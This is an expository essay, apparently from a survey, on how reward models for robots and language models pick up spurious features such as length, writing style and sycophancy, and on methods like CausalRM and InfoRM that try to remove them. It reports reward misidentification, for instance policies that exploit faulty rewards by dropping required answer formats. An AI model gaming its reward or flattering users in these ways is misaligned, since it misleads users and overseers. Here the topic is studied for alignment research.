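Hwang and colleagues claim up to 1.5 times the baselines' accuracy under such shifts. That fits the rise from 54%, for a model trained only on picking, to 82%. The ratio is about 1.4 against the multi-task model in the first row, and it can be far higher with images. But on pulling with numerical states, both versions of ReCouPLe did slightly worse than learning from comparisons alone. With images and four tasks, adding the reason as an extra loss achieved about two-thirds of ReCouPLe's improvement on picking.

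ReCouPLe does not need a reason for every choice. With numerical states and two tasks, the equality version still reached 78% on picking when only a quarter of the pairs had reasons. It improved with more comparisons, reaching 91% with 2,000 per task.

In Meta-World, another set of simulated robot tasks, the researchers gave good and bad pushes different background colours and swapped the colours for testing. The multi-task model without reasons ranked 37% of pairs correctly on one task and 23% on the other. ReCouPLe's inequality version reached 79% and 90%.

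The transfer test used three training tasks: pushing a puck, pushing it round a wall, and lifting it past a wall. The new task was lifting it with no wall. The equality version of ReCouPLe ranked 66% of the new task's pairs correctly and the inequality version 63%, compared with 55% for comparisons alone. Chance is 50%, and there were only 100 test pairs. The researchers report up to twice the baselines' policy performance on new tasks, but this was the only task they held out from training.

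### What the sentence contributes

Every choice in the main cube experiments came with the same reason, that the cube is larger. Because this reason never changed, it added no information about any particular comparison, and the task descriptions already contained the words "larger cube". In the reward model, ψ is a fixed direction, and the encoder learns which feature to represent along it. If the encoder were trained only on picking, where the larger cube is always red, it could represent redness along ψ and achieve an equally low loss.

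Sharing the direction between tasks makes this harder. The larger cube is red in picking and blue in placing, so if ψ encoded redness, it would fit one task but not the other. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training one feature to explain preferences across different tasks. Replacing the reason with an unrelated sentence would test this, but the paper's ablations don't include that test.

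The choice of language model also matters. The reward along the reason equals (φ · ψ)(ψ · θ) / ‖ψ‖². If the embeddings of the reason and the task are at right angles, ψ · θ is zero and the reason cannot explain any preference. The embedding may also mix concepts. Suppose the encoder records size on one axis and redness on the other, and a reason about size is embedded as ψ = (0.8, 0.6), which includes some colour. A large blue box at (1, 0) then scores 0.8 along ψ, but a small, intensely red one at (0, 2) scores 1.2.

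Hwang and colleagues tried 16 paraphrases per task, including some that mentioned colour, such as "red cube is larger". Accuracy on picking rose from 82% to 87%. This suggests that varied wording does not hurt the method, but the test did not measure whether the embedding separates size from colour.

### Letting a language model choose the inputs

An instruction can also indicate which parts of a scene matter. Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, used GPT-4 to pick out those parts for a simulated robot arm. The simulator had 29 types of object and 81 colours and textures. For an instruction such as "bring me something to drink water out of", the system asked GPT-4 about each type and each colour or texture in turn, then blanked out everything in the image except the objects that fitted its answers. The robot learned to act by copying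 demonstrations, not by learning a reward, but a reward model would need the same selection of features.

With 10 to 50 demonstrations, these policies succeeded more often than ones trained on the full image, and about as often as policies whose features people had chosen by hand. They also performed better with new textures and added distractors. In a study with 18 participants, correcting GPT-4's list took significantly less time than writing one from scratch.

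Some of GPT-4's answers were debatable. It listed bowls and containers as things to drink from but left out pans, which the researchers had counted. When the instruction asked for a vowel with several colours, it allowed plain yellow. It also listed T as a consonant, which the researchers had not. If the system blanks out pans, it cannot learn from demonstrations that they matter, however many demonstrations include them.

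Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, whose first author is not the Hwang of ReCouPLe, made such mistakes less final. Their robot carries a mug past a laptop and a person, and its state consists of 19 numbers. GPT-4o reads the instruction and marks each number as relevant (m_j = 1) or irrelevant (m_j = 0). The system keeps all the numbers but adds a penalty to the usual loss for learning from demonstrations:

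λ Σ_s Σ_j (1 − m_j) |r(s with number j changed) − r(s)|.

The change is random noise between 0 and 1. If the reward is a weighted sum and a supposedly irrelevant number has weight *w*, the noise shifts the reward by |*w*|/2 on average, which adds a penalty of λ|*w*|/2 in each state. With λ = 10, the value in the simulations, a weight of 0.2 adds a penalty of 1. Demonstrations that strongly support the weight can outweigh this penalty.

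The simulated people liked, disliked or ignored each of five features, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences. A model that only received the instruction as an extra input needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to reach accuracy comparable to that of the model trained with the penalty. A model that set irrelevant numbers to zero needed up to a third more. Setting numbers to zero worked well with perfect masks but poorly with masks from GPT-4o, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, while the penalty still helped with imperfect masks.

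| Instruction | Share of marked inputs that were relevant | Share of relevant inputs that were marked |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 79% | 100% |
| Vague, such as "Stay away" | 53% | 91% |
| Vague, then clarified | 71% | 88% |

To clarify vague instructions, the researchers gave GPT-5 the demonstration and the shortest path between the same endpoints, and asked it to infer what the person meant. It was right 76% of the time. With the clarified instructions, the masks kept fewer irrelevant inputs but missed slightly more relevant ones. Missing a relevant input is the more serious error, because the penalty then discourages the reward from depending on something the person cares about. These tests covered only six preferences, each with one relevant feature.

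Two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations of 50 assigned preferences on a real robot arm. *Regret* is the true reward lost by following the learned reward instead of the true one. It was 45% lower with GPT-4o's masks than when the instruction was only an extra input, and perfect masks lowered it by 59%.

Even a perfect mask only selects inputs, and a spurious feature can use the same inputs as a relevant one. For example, a mask for "Stay away from the laptop" must keep the positions of the hand and the laptop, so the model could still learn to reward the hand for being on the left of the desk.

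### Whether people know their reasons

Very few of the reasons in these experiments came from people. For Pragmatic Feature Preferences, 12 participants answered 30 questions each, and the flight test used human descriptions for 20 reward functions. The ReCouPLe experiments used only artificial reasons. The cube experiment used one sentence and its paraphrases, and the transfer test used 6,000 reasons drawn from a fixed list. Masked IRL's simulations also generated instructions from the features that truly mattered.

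In the transfer test, the program calculated how much each part of the true reward favoured the preferred clip, and chose a reason with probability proportional to the exponential of that amount. In the mug example, the laptop adds 2.0 to the lead of the path round it, and tilt subtracts 0.8. The simulated owner would cite the laptop 94% of the time and tilt the other 6%, although tilt counts against that path. The procedure therefore allows for some errors, but it starts from perfect knowledge of the reward. The 12 mushroom judges had similar knowledge, because the researchers taught them to calculate each mushroom's score from given weights.

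People explaining their own preferences may do worse. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and they cited differences that did not exist.

Wu ran a related test with 50 people who compared answers from AI systems. On four trials each, the page that asked for a reason showed the answer they had rejected as their choice. They missed 91% of these swaps. One person chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer as specific and accurate, although it called Lucifer a planet. Some of the other reasons still fitted the original choice, and some were too vague to fit either.

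The experiment misled people about what they had chosen, so it doesn't show that most ordinary reasons are false. The texts were also unfamiliar, and the participants had little at stake. In earlier studies of moral and political attitudes that Wu cites, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps. An owner worried about her laptop can probably say so correctly, but a paid rater with a slight preference between two long texts is less reliable. ReCouPLe would make the reward account for the choice through whatever reason the rater gave.

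A rationalised reason can still be useful. If a rater picks an answer for its length but says it was more thorough, she has given the standard she would endorse and left out the one that swayed her. But the label still records her choice, and if the longer answer was no more thorough, the model has to fit that label using a difference in thoroughness that doesn't exist.

People probably give incomplete reasons more often than false ones, and a language model fills the gaps with what people usually care about. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who tells a robot to throw away a can but doesn't mention that they always steer clear of electronics. A mask based on the instruction removes a laptop from the robot's input, so the robot can't learn to avoid it.

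Their system looks for behaviour that the instruction does not explain. If two demonstrations differ by more than a threshold although the masked scenes are the same, it asks GPT-4 which unspoken preferences might account for the difference, and how probable each one is. If one candidate is much more probable than the others, the system adds it to the instruction and builds a new mask. If the probabilities are spread out, as they might be for "pick up my favorite object", it asks the user. This only works when the demonstrations differ. If the owner's laptop always sits in the same spot, she may take the same detour around it every time, and the system will not ask about it.

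## Filtering the representations of language models

A designer can mask a robot's inputs one at a time because each is a named variable, such as the position of the laptop. Text has no separate inputs for features such as thoroughness, politeness or evasiveness. These features appear only in the internal representations of a network that processes the text, so several recent methods try to remove irrelevant features there.

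A reward model for text is usually a pretrained language model with a small scoring layer on top. In the standard design in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, the language model, or *backbone*, reads a prompt x and an answer y. Its internal vector at the end of the text is the representation h, and a single linear layer turns h into the reward:

h = f(x, y),  r = w · h.

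Developers then train the model on pairs of answers with the Bradley–Terry loss. The backbone has already learned from a vast amount of text, so it is less likely than a robot to lack a relevant feature. But length, tone and agreement with the user also help predict how a text continues, so the backbone probably represents them before this training. If one of them correlates with the raters' choices, a small change in w is enough to reward it.

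Suppose the owner of the mug robot has spilt coffee on her laptop and asks a language model whether a very hot hairdryer will dry it, adding that she thinks it will. In one answer, the model takes two sentences to advise her not to do this, and to unplug the laptop and turn it upside down. In another, it agrees with her for four paragraphs. A reward model that has learned to favour length or agreement may give the second answer a higher score. Researchers call the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy *sycophancy*.

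### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied these habits by leaving comparisons out of training. They trained the same kind of reward model on 25 subsets of a data set, so that each comparison was present in 20 subsets and absent from 5. For each comparison they calculated

memorisation = P(right choice | trained on it) − P(right choice | not trained on it),

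where each P is an average over the relevant models. If a model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.9 after seeing the comparison and 0.4 otherwise, the score is 0.5. A high score means that what the model learned from other people's comparisons did not carry over to this one.

The researchers used two public data sets. The first has 57,900 comparisons from about 1,400 people, who talked to 21 language models. The second has 137,000 comparisons from about 770 people, and one language model wrote all the answers. The researchers described each answer by 84 features, including length, emotion and politeness, and added known information about the users and conversations. A small network then predicted memorisation from the differences between the two answers. It explained 39% of the variation in the first data set and 33% in the second.

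In the first data set, memorisation depended most on which language model had written each answer. The reward model never received the language models' names, so it must have recognised their styles. It favoured answers from some language models, and did much worse on unseen comparisons in which a person had preferred an answer from a model it did not favour. It got more of these comparisons right after training on them, but only by learning them as exceptions.

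In the second data set, the models memorised comparisons from people with at most a secondary education, almost all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found that these people did not differ from other users in English proficiency or choice of topics, so they attribute the effect to the recruitment wave. But education and recruitment wave almost coincide, so the data can hardly distinguish their effects, much as the training comparisons could not separate a box's size from its colour.

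The models also relied too heavily on an answer's length and compliance (whether it did what the user asked). They predicted unseen choices well when the person had preferred the longer or more compliant answer, but had to memorise many cases in which the person preferred a brief answer or a refusal. In the first data set, the most heavily memorised group included cases in which the preferred answer was a single word.

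The results for sycophancy were weaker. Its three measures together contributed little, and the one that stood out was whether an answer accepted the user's framing of a question without challenging it. The models did worse on unseen comparisons when only the preferred answer did this, so they had not learned to reward it in general.

These reward models had only 1 billion parameters, though a scaled-down experiment with 3-billion-parameter models led to the same conclusions. The researchers trained them for three passes through the data, although accuracy on held-out data was best after one. The extra passes suit a study of memorisation but probably exaggerate how much a normally trained model memorises. The findings are associations, so they do not prove that a model computed its score from length or a writer's style.

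A larger model showed some of the same tendencies. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) tested an ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters on a standard benchmark. The model's scores correlated strongly with length, and less strongly with tone and sycophancy.

Reward models do not always favor longer answers, however. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning*, where reward models scored solutions to mathematics problems, the ordinary model and two of the alternatives tended to give longer correct solutions lower scores. A fixed bonus for brevity would have made that bias worse.

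### Naming the feature to remove

A designer who knows which feature is irrelevant can target it directly in training. Length is easy to target because a program can measure it. ODIN (Chen et al., 2024) splits the reward layer into a quality component and a length component.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) proposed a more general method. The designer sorts the training answers into groups, for instance by length or by whether they open with a flattering phrase. Training penalises the model if its outputs are distributed differently across groups. The penalty is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a distance between two distributions. In its simplest form, it is the squared difference between their averages. If short answers have an average score of 0.2 and long ones 0.8, the penalty is 0.6² = 0.36. More flexible versions also measure differences in spread and shape.

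Ye and colleagues target several features at once. A program computes each answer's length and variety of vocabulary, and GPT-4o rates sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness from 0 to 10. If A is the preferred answer and B the rejected one, the loss is

−log σ( r(A) − r(B) − λ₁K ) + λ₂ Σ_j corr(r, f_j)²,

where σ is the logistic function, f_j is one of the listed features, and the correlation is taken over a batch of answers. K measures how similar A and B are on these features:

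K = Σ_j α_j exp( −(f_j(A) − f_j(B))² / ω_j² ).

The weights α_j add up to 1, and ω_j sets how quickly similarity falls as the difference grows. K is 1 when the answers match on every listed feature and approaches 0 when they differ greatly. Training therefore pushes A's score slightly further above B's when length and the other listed features can't explain the choice. The effect is small because λ₁ never exceeds 0.1. If the model scores A and B equally, a matched pair changes the model's weights only about 5% more than a very different pair. The second term acts more directly by penalising any correlation between the reward and a listed feature.

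The trained model's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy. On RewardBench, a collection of comparisons with agreed answers, it averaged 87.8%, compared with 84.7% for an ordinary reward model of the same size and 87.0% for the next best model. On the harder RM-Bench, it averaged 71.0%, compared with 70.1% for the next best model. But at RM-Bench's hardest level it scored only 46.9%, which is worse than guessing, and five of the twelve other models did better. So a reward model can have almost no overall correlation with these features and still misjudge many of the hardest comparisons.

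Using correlation as the target is also a problem. Designers often describe their goal as *causal invariance*, meaning that the reward should not respond to a non-causal feature such as length. This can be read as requiring either that changing only an answer's length leaves its reward unchanged, or that reward and length are statistically independent across all answers. These requirements conflict if good answers tend to be longer.

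Suppose quality q and length l each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.5. The ideal reward r = q does not depend on length, but it has a correlation of 0.5 with it. Removing that correlation gives r = q − 0.5l. This reward does depend on length, because it gives the shorter of two equally good answers a higher score. Its correlation with quality also drops from 1 to about 0.87. A moderate penalty changes the reward in the same direction, but by less.

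### Keeping only what predicts preferences

Naming the feature doesn't help against a bias nobody has thought of. InfoRM, which Miao and colleagues introduced in 2024 and developed further in 2025, doesn't need a list of features. It puts an *information bottleneck* between the backbone and the scoring layer, using random noise to limit what passes through, as VIBES does.

An encoder turns h into a shorter vector z. For each number in z, the encoder chooses a mean μ and a standard deviation s, then draws the number from that normal distribution. The scoring layer uses z alone. The aim is to maximise

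I(z; preference) − λ I(h; z),

where I is mutual information. The first term asks z to predict the raters' choices, and the second charges for everything z retains about the text. Neither can be computed exactly, so training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss plus λ times the KL divergence between each number's distribution and a standard normal distribution. For one number this divergence is

½( μ² + s² − 1 − ln s² ).

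The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and s = 1 for every text, because the number is then pure noise. To record a yes-or-no feature fairly reliably, the encoder might use μ = +1 or −1 with s = 0.3, which gives a penalty of about 1.25 per answer.

This should remove details that do not help to predict the choices, such as the name of the city in a question about laptops. There is less reason to expect it to remove a detail that does predict them. *Factored Causal Representation Learning* created such a detail by adding the words "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of some answers in a data set of human preferences. In training, 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones had this prefix. The paper uses the prefix to represent sycophancy, although it is a stock phrase that indicates neither agreement nor quality.

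Only the preferred answer has the prefix in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs, and only the rejected answer has it in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Choosing the answer with the prefix, and guessing when both or neither have it, is therefore right 80% of the time. An ordinary reward model trained on the unaltered data was right only 71% of the time, so the prefix predicts the preferred answer better than what that model had learned about quality.

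The prefix alone can lower the Bradley–Terry loss by about 0.3 per pair. Recording it for both answers adds 2.5 to the KL divergence. With λ = 0.1, the value used for InfoRM, the penalty is 0.25, so keeping the prefix still lowers the total loss. A larger λ might remove the prefix, but it would tend to remove weaker signs of quality first. The bottleneck favours features that improve prediction a lot relative to the KL divergence they add, whether or not they are the reason for the choice.

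In the experiment, the bottleneck worked better than this calculation suggests. For testing, the researchers added the prefix to 30% of preferred and 30% of rejected answers, so it no longer predicted which answers were preferred. "Told" in the table means the method received the prefix as a named feature.

| Method | Told | Accuracy on the same data set | Accuracy on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
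| Ordinary reward model | no | 59.2% | 53.9% |
| ODIN | yes | 66.7% | 57.5% |
| MMD penalty | yes | 67.1% | 57.9% |
| InfoRM | no | 66.8% | 57.3% |
| CausalRM | no | 70.6% | 61.2% |

If the researchers added the prefix to each answer independently, exactly one answer had it in 42% of test pairs. A model that always followed the prefix in those pairs and kept its normal accuracy on the rest would score about 62%. The ordinary model scored 59%, which suggests that it followed the prefix in nearly all of them. InfoRM did much better and matched the two methods that were given information about what to ignore. One possible reason is that noise limits the influence of any single feature, so quality can sometimes outweigh the prefix even though z still contains it.

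InfoRM failed badly in another test, on mathematics problems. Its reward model had ordinary accuracy on held-out comparisons (66.1%, against 67.9% without a bottleneck). But when the researchers trained a language model to maximise its scores, the share of correct final answers fell from 66.9% to 48.0%. The language model had stopped putting its final answer in the required box, and many solutions were cut short. This is a text version of the reward misidentification that Tien and colleagues found in simulated robots. The researchers used InfoRM's recommended settings, but its original developers might have tuned it differently for mathematics.

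### Splitting the representation in two

CausalRM, the method that *Factored Causal Representation Learning* proposes, adds a second vector to the bottleneck. (A different paper from 2026 uses the same name for a method that learns from observed user behaviour.) The encoder turns h into a "causal" part z_c of 128 numbers and a "non-causal" part z_n of 512. It uses them as follows:

1. The reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in z_c, so the scoring layer never sees z_n.
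2. A decoder reconstructs h from both parts together, which discourages the encoder from simply discarding information.
3. A second scoring layer, the *adversary*, learns to predict the raters' choices from z_n alone.
4. Training changes the encoder and the backbone in the direction that makes the adversary's predictions worse.

The fourth step uses *gradient reversal*. The adversary calculates how z_n would have to change to improve its predictions, and training applies that change to the encoder with the opposite sign. The full objective for everything except the adversary is to minimise

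L_pref + λ_c KL_c + λ_rec ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ_n KL_n − λ_adv L_adv.

L_pref is the Bradley–Terry loss on z_c, ĥ is the reconstruction of h, and the two KL terms are bottlenecks on the two parts. L_adv is the adversary's Bradley–Terry loss, which the adversary is trained to minimise and the encoder is trained to increase. In the experiments, λ_adv was 0.05 and the other three weights were 0.001.

The researchers used backbones with 7 billion parameters. CausalRM correctly ranked 70.1% of mathematics pairs and 72.3% of dialogue pairs, compared with 67.9% and 70.6% for an ordinary reward model. Its advantage was slightly larger on other benchmarks, at 2.6 points for both kinds of task, but the ordinary model did better on competition mathematics (60.2% against 58.4%).

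The improvement carried over to language models trained on the rewards. Training with CausalRM produced correct final answers to 74.0% of mathematics problems, compared with 67.8% for the ordinary reward model and 72.5% for GoalRM, the best rival. In dialogue, a language model acting as judge preferred CausalRM's answers to the ordinary method's in 55% of cases and declared a tie in 33%. Two other judges agreed on the overall ranking. All three judges were language models, so they may share some of the biases under study.

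To test how length affected reward, the researchers grouped correct mathematics solutions by length and compared the average reward in each group. The standard deviation between groups was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for the MMD penalty and 0.12 for ODIN, although the last two had been given length as a named feature. Independence from length is a sensible standard here because every solution had the right final answer, so there was no obvious reason for a longer one to score higher.

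CausalRM's lower sensitivity to length could have meant that it was less sensitive to everything, so the researchers also tested whether it responded to correctness. They changed only the final answer in each solution. When they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, CausalRM lowered its score 86% of the time, compared with 65% for the ordinary model and 29% for InfoRM. The results were similar for score increases when they replaced wrong answers with correct ones.

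### If length predicts the labels

Suppose raters tend to choose longer answers throughout the training data. CausalRM should then put length in z_n, where it cannot affect the reward. We can check each term of the objective to see whether any of them makes it do so.

The Bradley–Terry loss falls if z_c contains length, because length helps to predict the choices. The bottleneck on z_c penalises length, but also thoroughness and accuracy. With a weight of 0.001, keeping a predictor as strong as the artificial prefix would add about 0.0025 to the weighted penalty and lower the Bradley–Terry loss by about 0.3. The reconstruction term requires z_c or z_n to contain length but favours neither, and the bottleneck on z_n penalises storing it there.

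The adversary makes matters worse because it is meant to clear z_n, the non-causal part, of anything that predicts the labels. Length predicts them, so training pushes it out of z_n and into the only other place for it, the part that sets the reward. No term in the objective distinguishes a cause of the rater's choice from something that merely accompanies it. If length does not predict the labels, it can stay in z_n, but then using it would do little to improve the reward model's predictions anyway.

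The paper's ablations, which removed one component at a time, do not fit this reasoning well. The table shows accuracy on the altered dialogue data, where the prefix predicted preferences in training but not in testing.

| Version of CausalRM | Same data set | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 70.6% | 61.2% |
| One part instead of two | 66.8% | 57.3% |
| No adversary | 67.3% | 57.2% |
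| No reconstruction | 70.2% | 58.6% |
| No bottleneck on z_c | 70.1% | 57.1% |
| No bottleneck on z_n | 63.9% | 59.0% |
| No bottleneck on either | 46.0% | 48.0% |

Removing the adversary made the model rely more on the prefix, even though the change should have made it easier for the prefix to stay in z_n. In the length test on mathematics, the standard deviation between length groups also rose, from 0.03 to 0.13 without the adversary and to 0.14 with only one part.

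The adversary may help for a reason largely unrelated to the intended split, because its reversed gradient also reaches the backbone that both parts share. An adversary with a single linear layer will find easy clues first, such as a fixed opening phrase. Making that clue harder to detect in the backbone could also weaken it in z_c, while subtler signs of quality remain. If this is right, the method penalises features that are easy to detect, which are often but not always spurious. Measuring how accurately length or the prefix can be predicted from each part would help test this explanation.

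Some of the ablations are also difficult to interpret. The results of the ablation with one part instead of two are identical to InfoRM's in the main comparison, where the bottleneck had a weight of 0.1. If they come from the same runs, that ablation removed the split and also made the bottleneck a hundred times stronger. Without either bottleneck, accuracy on the same data set fell to 46%. Following a random prefix would give at least 50% on average, so something else must have gone wrong in training.

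The evidence therefore supports CausalRM as a useful way to train reward models, but not the claim that its two parts separate causes from coincidences. It is also unclear how the benefit changes with model size, because the researchers trained CausalRM on backbones with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters but compared it with the ordinary method only at 7 billion.

### What the guarantees assume

The missing information has to come from outside the comparisons, as with the coloured boxes. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) specifies two kinds of information that would be enough. Its theorems concern *identifiability*, meaning that the observed data determine the hidden factors uniquely. They guarantee this for the relevant factors as a group, up to a reversible change of coordinates.

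The first theorem assumes that each text has a recorded value of the spurious attribute S, such as the answer's length or whether it opens by agreeing with the user. The hidden factors behind the texts that are statistically independent of S form Z_C, which the reward model should use, and the rest form Z_S. The theorem also assumes that the hidden factors can be recovered from the text, and that for any set of situations whose definition involves Z_S, the probability of that set differs between at least two values of S.

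In outline, the proof is that a model that fits the data must learn a version of Z_C whose distribution is the same for every value of S. If that version contained anything from Z_S, some set of its values would become more or less common as S changed, which contradicts this requirement. Two values of S can be enough, whereas an earlier result needed more than twice as many values as there are spurious factors.

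In practice, Ng and colleagues first train an encoder and a decoder to reconstruct the texts, while penalising any statistical dependence between the estimated Z_C and S. They then fit a reward model to comparisons using only Z_C. In one experiment, the phrase "Yes, you are right." accompanied correct answers much more often in training than in some of the test sets. In another, shoe reviews that mentioned colour were positive in training and those that mentioned size were negative. The strength of these associations varied across the test sets, and the table shows the lowest accuracy over all of them.

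| Reward model | Agreeing phrase | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| MMD penalty | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Ng and colleagues | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |

On the shoe reviews, the ordinary model and the MMD penalty did much worse than chance because they followed the wrong cue. In an ablation, a reward model that used both Z_C and Z_S reached an accuracy of 0.55, so most of the new method's improvement over 0.31 came without discarding the spurious part. Discarding it mattered more for a separate measure of bias, which fell from 0.42 to 0.15. The backbone was BERT, a much older and smaller model than those in the other studies, and with an accuracy of about 0.6, the new method still got about 40% of its predictions wrong.

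The second theorem does not need S. It uses several raters whose rewards are weighted sums of different hidden factors. If the first rater responds to factors 1 to 4 and the second to factors 3 to 5, the shared factors are 3 and 4. Under further assumptions about how much the raters and texts vary, the data identify this shared group. The group equals the set of relevant factors if every rater responds to every relevant factor and no spurious factor influences every rater.

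Under the second condition, the method keeps length if every rater is swayed by it, because nothing in their comparisons can distinguish it from a real reason. The method also discards any real preference that even one rater doesn't share, such as a wish for gentler answers. Ng and colleagues tested only the version with a recorded attribute, so we don't yet know how well the idea works with real raters.

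CausalRM has a similar theorem, which requires the varied training environments mentioned earlier. To rule out length, the proof must also assume that the learned z_c has the same distribution in every environment. But the training objective contains no environment labels and no term that compares environments, so a model can minimise it without satisfying this assumption.

### When people care about style

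All of these methods aim to remove certain features that people sometimes want. Someone following instructions with wet hands may prefer a short numbered list to the same steps in a paragraph. Someone who has just lost a week's work may want a kind answer. In such cases, changing only the style changes the true reward, so style is relevant under the earlier definition.

Even the identity of the writing model may carry useful information. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their reward models tended to favour the same writers that people did, presumably in part because some of those writers gave better answers. A reward model that ignored every trace of a writer's style could lose signs of clarity or care along with the mannerisms, but one that relies on style will score answers wrongly when a favoured writer makes a mistake.

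The methods that need a named feature depend on the designer choosing features that are in fact irrelevant. Ye and colleagues include creativity and helpfulness, as rated by GPT-4o, among the features that should not correlate with the reward, but a reward model for an assistant is largely supposed to measure helpfulness. The penalty was mild enough for accuracy on the benchmarks to improve, but with a stronger one, the model would increasingly reward answers for qualities other than helpfulness.

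The first theorem of Ng and colleagues has a related difficulty. If S is length and thorough answers tend to be long, thoroughness is not independent of S. It therefore belongs to Z_S by definition, and a method that worked perfectly would discard it. The researchers avoided this in their experiments by using attributes they had attached to the answers or selected for artificially. In ordinary conversation, length, tone and agreement are often somewhat related to quality; for example, agreement is the right response when the user is right.

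The right length depends on the request. Suppose half of all prompts ask for a detailed essay and the other half for a single sentence. A good reward should rise with length for the first group and fall with it for the second. Its overall correlation with length could be zero, so a penalty on that correlation would not affect it. But if 80% of the prompts asked for essays, the same reward would correlate with length and be penalized, even though it would be just as accurate on every prompt.

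As with the boxes, comparisons that vary style and content separately would make the choice of features depend less on the designer's guess. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest also testing reward models on answers from language models, or choices from groups of users, that were absent from training. This would show whether a learned preference depends on particular language models or raters. It would not detect a preference for length that all raters share, so someone would also have to ask the raters whether they want to keep it.

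## Whether features must be learned before the reward

Most methods with a separate stage for learning features put it before the reward. The paper on *SIRL* gives a direct argument for this order. If the goal is a representation that carries over to new tasks, people should give input meant to teach the representation, instead of input meant to teach a whole reward in the hope that good features emerge along the way. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

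1. Feedback about the reward does not determine which features matter.
2. Input aimed at the features does determine them, and with less human effort.
3. Features learned once serve many tasks and many people.
4. Mistakes in learning the features cost less than the mistakes this stage prevents.

The conclusion about a separate stage for learning features could take three forms, from strongest to weakest. The stage might be *necessary*, meaning that a system that learns features and reward together would always fail. It might be *useful*, giving a better reward for the same effort regardless of how much feedback there is. Or it might be *useful only when feedback is scarce*, losing its advantage as comparisons accumulate.

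Features do not always have to be learned in a separate stage before the reward. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons without such a stage. A separate stage could still be necessary for harder tasks, and the two weaker conclusions remain open.

### Comparisons that break the correlation

If the reward is a weighted sum of *k* known features, comparisons can determine the weights exactly when the feature differences between the compared options span all *k* dimensions. This is because a comparison only provides information about the difference between the two options' features. For example, large red toy boxes and small blue ones differ by (1, 1) in size and redness, so comparing them is not enough to determine both weights. Adding comparisons between large blue and small red boxes, which differ by (1, −1), is enough. So whether feedback leaves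 the features undetermined depends on what people compare, and a robot can influence that by choosing its questions, which is called *active learning*.

The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all fit the original comparisons. Suppose the robot considers them equally likely. If it asks the person to choose between a large blue box and a small red one, and the person picks the large blue box, the probability of (2, 0) rises to 59%. After three such answers, it is 84%.

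However, someone has to supply a large blue box, and the robot has to recognise that this question is worth asking. A common approach is to train several reward models and ask about pairs that they rank differently. If the camera records redness on a larger scale than size, all the models may confidently rank the small red box higher, and the robot won't ask.

Experiments with more varied or better-chosen feedback have had mixed results. When Hwang and colleagues trained one model on tasks with different colours, its accuracy on colour-swapped images improved but was still far from reliable. Merker and colleagues did better by requesting demonstrations aimed at particular features than by requesting them at random, but their robot already had the features.

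Another option is *iterative* feedback, in which people judge the policy's latest behaviour. This should help with reward misidentification, because people see the behaviour that the faulty reward scores highly. Tien and colleagues tried it in an appendix. They started with a reward and a policy trained on recorded trajectories. In each round, they sampled 10 trajectories from the latest policy and compared them with one another and with all the recorded ones. They then trained the reward for 10 more passes through the enlarged data and the policy for 100 more iterations. After 50 rounds, the reward model had very low test error, but the policy still behaved poorly.

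A shortage of comparisons can't easily explain this. Even with 40 recorded trajectories, the smallest set in the paper, each round would add 445 comparisons (10 × 40 + 45), for a total of more than 22,000. But the test was preliminary. The researchers kept training the same reward network, which may have made its early errors harder to undo, and they sampled trajectories without selecting the most informative ones. They still think active and iterative methods may ease some of the problems. Christiano and colleagues had more success with feedback throughout training, which avoided the bizarre behaviour they saw when they collected all the comparisons at the start.

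The comparisons seem to have been only part of the problem. When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant inputs from the reaching task, the reward model also became slightly more accurate on held-out comparisons. The training data must therefore have contained some evidence that those inputs were irrelevant, which the network did not use. This is evidence that a separate stage for learning features is useful, even where the feedback could in principle determine them.

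Removing irrelevant inputs is not always enough, though. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft has to land gently, and eight of the nine inputs matter to the true reward. The reward learned from the largest data set ranked 94% of test pairs correctly, but the resulting policy had a true reward of −747, compared with 179 for a policy trained on the true reward. The true reward depends on distance from the landing pad and on the size of the tilt, while the inputs are signed coordinates and a signed angle. A feature stage would have to construct the right quantities from these inputs. (The true reward also compares each moment with the previous one, which the inputs leave out, so missing information may be partly to blame.)

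### What pretrained models already supply

Teaching features takes effort too. Bobu and colleagues conclude in their 2024 review that a better structured representation improves alignment and performance but always requires more human effort. People can spend that effort on task data, on building the structure, or on designing a good substitute task. Supporting the second premise therefore requires evidence that an hour spent teaching features achieves more than an hour spent on comparisons.

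The simulations in *SIRL* come close to such a test. They compared similarity questions with the same number of preference questions, and the similarity questions produced better features. But the effort wasn't equal, because a similarity question requires watching three trajectories instead of two. A similarity answer also has three possible values, so it can carry up to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a preference answer.

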